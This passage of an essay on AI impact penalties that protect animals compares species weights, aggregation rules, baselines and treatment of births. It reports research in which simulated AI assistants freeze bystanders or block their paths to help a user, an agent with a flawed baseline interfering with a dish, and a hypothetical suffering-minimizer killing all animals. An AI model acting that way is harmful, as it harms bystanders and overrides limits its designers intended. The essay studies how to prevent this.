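A designer who rejects that assumption needs a weight for each species. One candidate is the *welfare range*, an estimate of how much pleasure and suffering an animal can feel compared with a human. Anima International's *What would an animal-aligned AI be aligned to?* cites estimates by the research group Rethink Priorities. The median for pigs is 0.515, with a 90% range from 0.005 to 1.031. The median for shrimps is 0.031, with a range from 0 to 1.149. By the medians, one pig counts for as much as about 17 shrimps, but the ranges overlap so much that a shrimp might count for more than a pig.

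Some people base such weights on the number of neurons $N$ in an animal's nervous system, using a formula like $w = N^{\,n}$. If one animal has a thousand times as many neurons as another, it counts for a thousand times as much when $n$ is 1, about 32 times as much when $n$ is 0.5, and the same when $n$ is 0. The Anima International article gives a 55% chance that $n$ is below 1, and expresses doubt that the formula makes sense at all.

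Rough weights are probably still better than none. A designer could use the pig's median for the hedgehog and the shrimp's for the beetle, though this would be little more than a guess. Killing the hedgehog would then be as bad as killing 17 beetles. The weights should multiply each animal's percentage loss rather than its loss in bits, because otherwise how much a beetle counts would depend on the size of the squares.

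Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues suggest that their caring coefficients, which set how much each individual counts, could also correct for differences in scale, though they admit that suitable values may be hard to find. I would keep the weighting of individuals separate from the correction for scale, but their proposal uses one coefficient for both.

### Adding up losses or protecting the worst-off

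Even with agreed units, the designer has to choose a rule for combining the animals' losses. Suppose the owner can put the mower's dock in one of three places in a garden with a hedgehog, a toad and ten beetles. The percentages show how well each animal can meet its needs. The weighted total gives each beetle a weight of 0.05 and the hedgehog and toad a weight of 1 each.

| Dock | Hedgehog | Toad | Each beetle | Total loss | Weighted loss | Worst-off animal |
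|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 40% | 50% | 0 | 0 | 40% |
| By the hedge | 60% | 40% | 50% | 30 | 30 | 40% |
| By the pond | 90% | 25% | 50% | 15 | 15 | 25% |
| On the log pile | 90% | 40% | 38% | 120 | 6 | 38% |

The pond ranks first under a plain sum, the log pile under a weighted sum, and the hedge under a rule that protects the worst-off animal. If no animal may fall below 30%, the pond is ruled out and the hedge ranks first under a plain sum. Lowering the threshold to 20% allows the pond again.

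In a plain sum, many tiny losses can outweigh one terrible loss. If a thousand ants each lose 0.1%, the total is the same as for killing a hedgehog. Weights reduce this problem but can create others. In one of Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues' examples, three agents want to reach an exit, and one of them loses 20 points whenever somebody walks through its garden. If the acting agent gives the garden's owner a weight of 0, it takes the shortcut through the garden. If the weight is 1, it walks around. If the weight is 10, it gives up 50 points to build a fence, which forces the third agent to take the long way too. A machine that gave a rare toad a very high weight might likewise fence a hedgehog out of the pond.

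The worst-off rule, known as *maximin*, depends only on the worst-off animal. In the example, the mower could reduce the hedgehog from 90% to 41% without penalty. A worse problem is that some animal in a garden is nearly always about to die. If a beetle is at 0% whatever the mower does, the rule gives all of the mower's actions the same score.

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues' version multiplies each individual's expected value by its caring coefficient and takes the lowest result. This works when values are negative, as in test worlds where each step loses a point. With percentages, however, a higher coefficient gives an individual less priority. A hedgehog at 60% with a coefficient of 2 scores 120%, so the agent attends instead to a beetle at 90% with a coefficient of 1. Using the largest weighted loss instead of the lowest weighted level avoids this problem.

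Thresholds are useful for ruling out severe harm but less useful for ignoring small harms. If the penalty ignores any loss below 1%, a machine can close off a hedgehog's feeding ground one board at a time without penalty. A weighted sum of percentage losses, with an extra penalty for pushing any animal below a minimum, seems the most sensible compromise, although somebody has to choose the weights and the minimum.

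### Assistants that disempower bystanders

Most machines serve somebody, and animals are usually bystanders. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) studied what happens to bystanders when an AI assistant learns to help one user, in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*. Both users and bystanders were simulated people on a five-by-five grid, so the results don't show how animals would fare.

They add up the bystander's effective empowerment over a whole episode, with later steps counting for less. If $J_B(\pi)$ is the expected total when the assistant follows policy $\pi$, *bystander disempowerment* is

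$$D_B = J_B(\pi_{\text{ref}}) - J_B(\pi_A)$$

Here $\pi_A$ is the assistant's learned policy and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a reference policy. The assistant disempowers the bystander if $D_B$ is above zero. Because $D_B$ is computed from totals over time, an assistant can trap the bystander for a while without counting as disempowering it, provided it makes up for the loss later.

Yang and colleagues also give a condition under which this must happen. A *trade-off action* raises the user's present and future empowerment and lowers the bystander's by at least $\delta_B$, compared with the reference. Let $\eta$ be how much more often the assistant takes such actions than the reference policy would, with later actions again counting for less. If everything else the assistant does gives the bystander back at most $\epsilon$, then the bystander loses overall whenever

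$$\eta\,\delta_B > \epsilon$$

For example, ten extra trade-off actions that each reduce the bystander's options by 0.3 bits cause a total loss of 3 bits, which outweighs a gain of 2 bits elsewhere. This is mostly arithmetic, but it shows that harm depends on how often the assistant takes such actions, as well as on whether the surroundings allow them.

To see how common the problem was, the researchers generated 100 layouts for each of four kinds of assistant. The assistant learned either to maximize the user's effective empowerment or to help with the user's inferred goal. The table gives the share of layouts in which the assistant disempowered the bystander.

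| What the assistant could do | Maximizing the user's empowerment | Helping with the inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes beside it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes beside it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The overall range was therefore 27% to 96%. These rates apply to layouts from a program designed to place boxes around the user, so they are not estimates for ordinary homes or gardens.

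Some assistants stood on the bystander's goal or blocked a narrow passage. Those that could freeze the bystander often did so when it moved near the user. Yang and colleagues suspect that the goal-inferring assistant treated the bystander's movements as noise that got in the user's way. The other assistant calculated the user's empowerment as if the bystander would move at random, so it had less reason to stop the bystander. Similarly, a mower whose only goal is a tidy lawn could benefit from shutting a hedgehog in its nest.

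In one layout, the bystander started out trapped behind a box and the assistant never freed it. This counted as disempowerment because the reference assistant acted at random and would sometimes have moved the box. If the reference were an inactive assistant, leaving the bystander trapped would incur no penalty. The choice of reference therefore determines whether a mower is penalized for not rescuing a hedgehog that was already stuck.

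The researchers also tried an assistant that maximized the sum of the user's and bystander's empowerment. In 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, the new one increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. But the user's reward fell significantly (p < 0.001). Yang and colleagues say there is no correct answer about whom to favour, and that the method requires information about what actions every bystander can take. That information would be hard to get in a garden with hundreds of insects.

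### Competitors and flocks

Animals also limit each other's options. Suppose two hedgehogs could use the same nest, but only one at a time. If the designer calculates each animal's options as if the other would give way, blocking the nest counts as two losses. If the designer instead assumes that the larger hedgehog always gets the nest, blocking it counts as one loss, which is more accurate.

Adding up the results for each animal doesn't settle which one should get a contested nest. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues tested two agents that needed the same key at the same time. Whichever went first lost 25 points and the other lost 33, so the total was the same either way. Who waited depended on one agent's caring coefficient, the weight it gave to the other's outcome. It let the other go first when that coefficient was above 1.

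Shah and colleagues simulated two pendulums joined by an elastic tendon, each with an agent that could turn its own hinge. When each agent tried to increase its own empowerment and one was much stronger, the stronger agent tended to swing itself upright and hold the weaker one back. Agents of similar strength could both get upright, but each generally had less empowerment than an agent that dominated its partner. When one agent tried to increase the other's empowerment instead, the other could get upright with less strength of its own.

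In one simulated flock, ordinary flocking made all the agents turn the same way, and their average empowerment fell because each had less control over its heading. A machine that scattered a real flock could therefore raise every bird's calculated empowerment and incur no penalty, even if the birds had been safer together. Counting safety from predators among the birds' needs would help correct this.

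Shah and colleagues also had 99 agents maximize the empowerment of a single leader. The 99 lined up while the leader moved against them, so they gave up their own freedom of direction to increase the leader's. This is an extreme case of how giving one animal a high weight can reduce the options of the rest.

### A gap in the hedge

A predator's options can include killing its prey. Suppose a hedge separates a fox from a rabbit, and each can reach 16 places on its own side, so each has 4 bits of empowerment. If a gap opens in the hedge, the fox can reach all 32 places, and its empowerment rises to 5 bits. The rabbit is too slow to use the gap, and the fox now catches it half the time whatever the rabbit does, so the rabbit's empowerment falls to 2 bits.

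If a machine opens such a gap, a loss-only penalty counts the rabbit's loss of 2 bits and ignores the fox's gain. If the machine closes an existing gap, the penalty counts the fox's loss of 1 bit and ignores the rabbit's gain. In both cases, the penalty gives the machine a reason to leave the hedge as it is, regardless of which animal benefits.

Counting gains as well as losses would produce a disturbing judgment. A fox eats many rabbits in its life, so if each rabbit counts as much as the fox, the total is higher without foxes. Species weights don't remove the problem. With the guessed weights above, a hedgehog counts as much as 17 beetles, but it will eat far more than that in its life. An agent that got full credit for the beetles it saved would have a reason to kill hedgehogs.

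A designer could avoid the conflict by leaving hunting off the fox's list of options. But then a machine could keep the fox away from all its prey without penalty, at least until the fox began to starve.

### The incentive to stop predation

A poor baseline can make an agent interfere with predators even when the penalty counts only losses. Suppose the designer of a garden robot uses the starting state, in which the gap is open, as the baseline. If the gap stays open, the fox eventually catches the rabbit, and the robot is penalized 2 bits at every step from then on. The robot closes the gap because it would then be penalized only 1 bit per step, for the fox's lost options.

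Such a penalty can be worse than none. In the sushi experiment by Krakovna and colleagues, two penalties with this baseline made the agent take the dish away. An agent without any penalty usually left the dish alone, and agents with either inaction baseline almost always did.

Under the inaction baseline, the rabbit's chances are the same in both worlds, so the robot incurs no penalty when the fox catches the rabbit. If the robot drove the fox away, it would incur a 1-bit penalty and receive no reward.

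The comparison has to use each rabbit's chance of dying, not the outcome of a single simulated night. If the robot's headlight delays the fox by a second, the fox may catch a different rabbit. Comparing the actual night with one simulated night would then penalize the robot for that rabbit's death, even though the headlight had not made the hunt any more dangerous. If each of ten rabbits had a 10% chance of dying with or without the headlight, the headlight adds no expected loss.

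People who want to reduce the suffering of wild animals can object that this baseline treats nature as harmless. *AI Ethics and Value Alignment for Nonhuman Animals* describes the debate. Brian Tomasik argues that cancer and malaria are natural too, yet people rightly resist them, and that the harm nature does to animals affects far more individuals. David Pearce proposes using technology such as genetic engineering to abolish suffering. Opponents warn that large interventions could have unintended ecological consequences.

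Suffering can be just as bad when no machine causes it, as the objection says. But an impact penalty is meant to limit what an agent does outside its task, and a mower with a crude model of foxes is poorly suited to redesigning an ecosystem. People who favour intervention can assign it to a machine built and supervised for that purpose. They would still need to decide which of the fox's losses to accept, because a large penalty for those losses could prevent the intervention.

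Small rescues are less of a problem. Ziesche notes that nobody disputes freeing trapped animals or treating sick ones. A loss-only penalty allows a robot to free a hedgehog from a drain if no other animal loses options as a result, but the penalty gives the robot no reason to do so.

### Ziesche on combining values

Ziesche calls the general problem *value aggregation* and describes two main approaches. A top-down approach starts from agreed principles, as with human rights, and could give animals rights too. A bottom-up approach combines the preferences of individuals. Ziesche thinks that rights alone would largely preserve the present situation, including the suffering animals cause each other, and wants AI systems to attempt more.

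One idea is to extend *coherent extrapolated volition*, a proposal that AI should follow what people would want if they knew more and thought faster, to animals. An AI system might then override an animal's immediate preference, such as licking a wound, in favour of its long-term health. This is easier to accept for one animal's choices than for conflicts between animals, because even if both were better informed, a fox would presumably still want to eat a rabbit and the rabbit would still want to escape.

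Ziesche also warns that an AI system told to minimize suffering might painlessly kill all animals, and suggests giving great weight to self-preservation to prevent this. Penalties on lost options also help prevent it, because killing an animal removes all its options. They give less protection against an AI system that sterilizes animals and lets them live out their lives, because animals that are never born have no options to lose.

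### Births and replacements

Suppose a mower kills the hedgehog in a garden and another soon moves in. Whether this counts as a loss depends on whether the penalty compares individuals or totals. With $w_i$ as the weight of animal $i$ and $V_i$ as its ability to meet its needs, the two versions are

$$d_{\text{ind}} = \sum_i w_i \max\big(V_i(s') - V_i(s),\,0\big)$$

$$d_{\text{pop}} = \max\Big(\sum_i w_i V_i(s') - \sum_i w_i V_i(s),\; 0\Big)$$

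where $s'$ is again the baseline state. If the newcomer would otherwise have died for lack of a territory, the population total is the same as before and $d_{\text{pop}}$ is zero. The individual version still counts the whole loss of the first hedgehog. It can never be lower than the population version, because one animal's gain can't cancel another's loss. For animals that are already alive, the individual version is surely better, since the dead hedgehog gets nothing from its successor.

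Animals that do not yet exist are harder to include. If the mower's noise prevents two hedgehogs from mating, four young may never be born. Counting each of them as a full loss would make this four times as bad as killing their mother. Even a minute's delay in mating may lead to four different young being born. The individual version would then count four lost lives, even though the litter is the same size.

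A designer could compare living animals individually and future animals only by number:

$$d = \sum_{i\ \text{alive}} w_i \max\big(V_i(s') - V_i(s),\,0\big) + \kappa \max(N' - N,\,0)$$

Here $N'$ is the expected number of future young in the baseline, where the mower is absent, $N$ is the expected number when it is present, and $\kappa$ sets how much each missing birth counts. The one-minute delay then adds no penalty. Choosing $\kappa$ requires a view on whether it is bad for there to be fewer animals, which neither empowerment nor attainable utility can provide.

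The horizon is especially important for species that have thousands of young. Suppose a frog lays 2,000 eggs in a puddle, of which 200 would become froglets and two would live to breed. If a machine drains the puddle, 2,000 fewer animals are alive the next day, 200 fewer that summer, and two fewer a few years later. With equal weights, the loss is a thousand times larger at the shortest of these horizons than at the longest.

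More tadpoles may not be better. Ziesche cites the argument that evolution causes enormous suffering because it favours reproductive success over individual wellbeing. If most tadpoles' short lives contain more suffering than pleasure, a penalty for preventing those lives has the wrong sign. Anima International lists how far to intervene in nature as a question on which animal ethicists are divided or clueless, so a designer might reasonably give $\kappa$ a low value for frogs.

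Conservation gives a separate reason to count populations. Killing ten hedgehogs is equally bad for those ten whether 20 or 20,000 live in the region, but if there are only 20, it halves the population. Ziesche observes that international agreements mostly protect species from extinction rather than the welfare of individual animals. Ziesche assumes that all animals prefer to preserve themselves, and concludes that conserving endangered species should be a priority. But a hedgehog's interest in staying alive doesn't include an interest in more hedgehogs existing after it dies, so a penalty meant to protect a species needs a separate term for the species.

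### How much concern is enough

A less ambitious approach is to avoid harming animals wherever this requires no significant sacrifice. Tse, Moret and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment*, argue that people should prevent harm to animals under this condition, and that AI systems should therefore have at least a basic level of concern for animal welfare.

The word "basic" led to a dispute with Coghlan and Parker, who wrote a commentary on the paper. According to its abstract on PhilPeople, the 2026 reply, *Navigating AI-Animal Alignment*, attributes the emphasis on basic alignment to practical constraints rather than a limit in principle. It agrees that the right degree of concern can vary with the AI system's purpose, and argues for going beyond the basic level as this becomes feasible and desirable. The remaining disagreement seems to be more about what to ask for now than about how much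 animals matter.

Animal Ethics' *Why current language models should align with the consideration of all sentient beings* (2026) distinguishes basic from strong alignment. Basic alignment means avoiding significant suffering when this requires no significant sacrifice of other goals, for example by changing a self-driving vehicle's route when doing so has minimal drawbacks. Strong alignment would mean accepting significant sacrifices to avoid harm. Animal Ethics considers strong alignment consistent with equal moral consideration but difficult to achieve widely at present.

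Basic alignment limits how many points a mower will give up to avoid harming animals. If the limit is three, the mower will make a two-point detour for either a hedgehog or a beetle, so the designer doesn't have to compare the two species. But it won't make a five-point detour, even for a litter of hedgehogs. An impact penalty sets no such limit, so a large enough loss to the animals can justify any detour.

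Limiting how much the machine may give up also doesn't help when it must choose between animals. It may give up nothing by either opening or closing the gap in the hedge, but one action harms the rabbit and the other harms the fox. A lawn mower can usually leave the hedge alone, but a machine that manages a nature reserve would regularly have to make such choices, and its designer would need to decide how to weigh foxes against rabbits.
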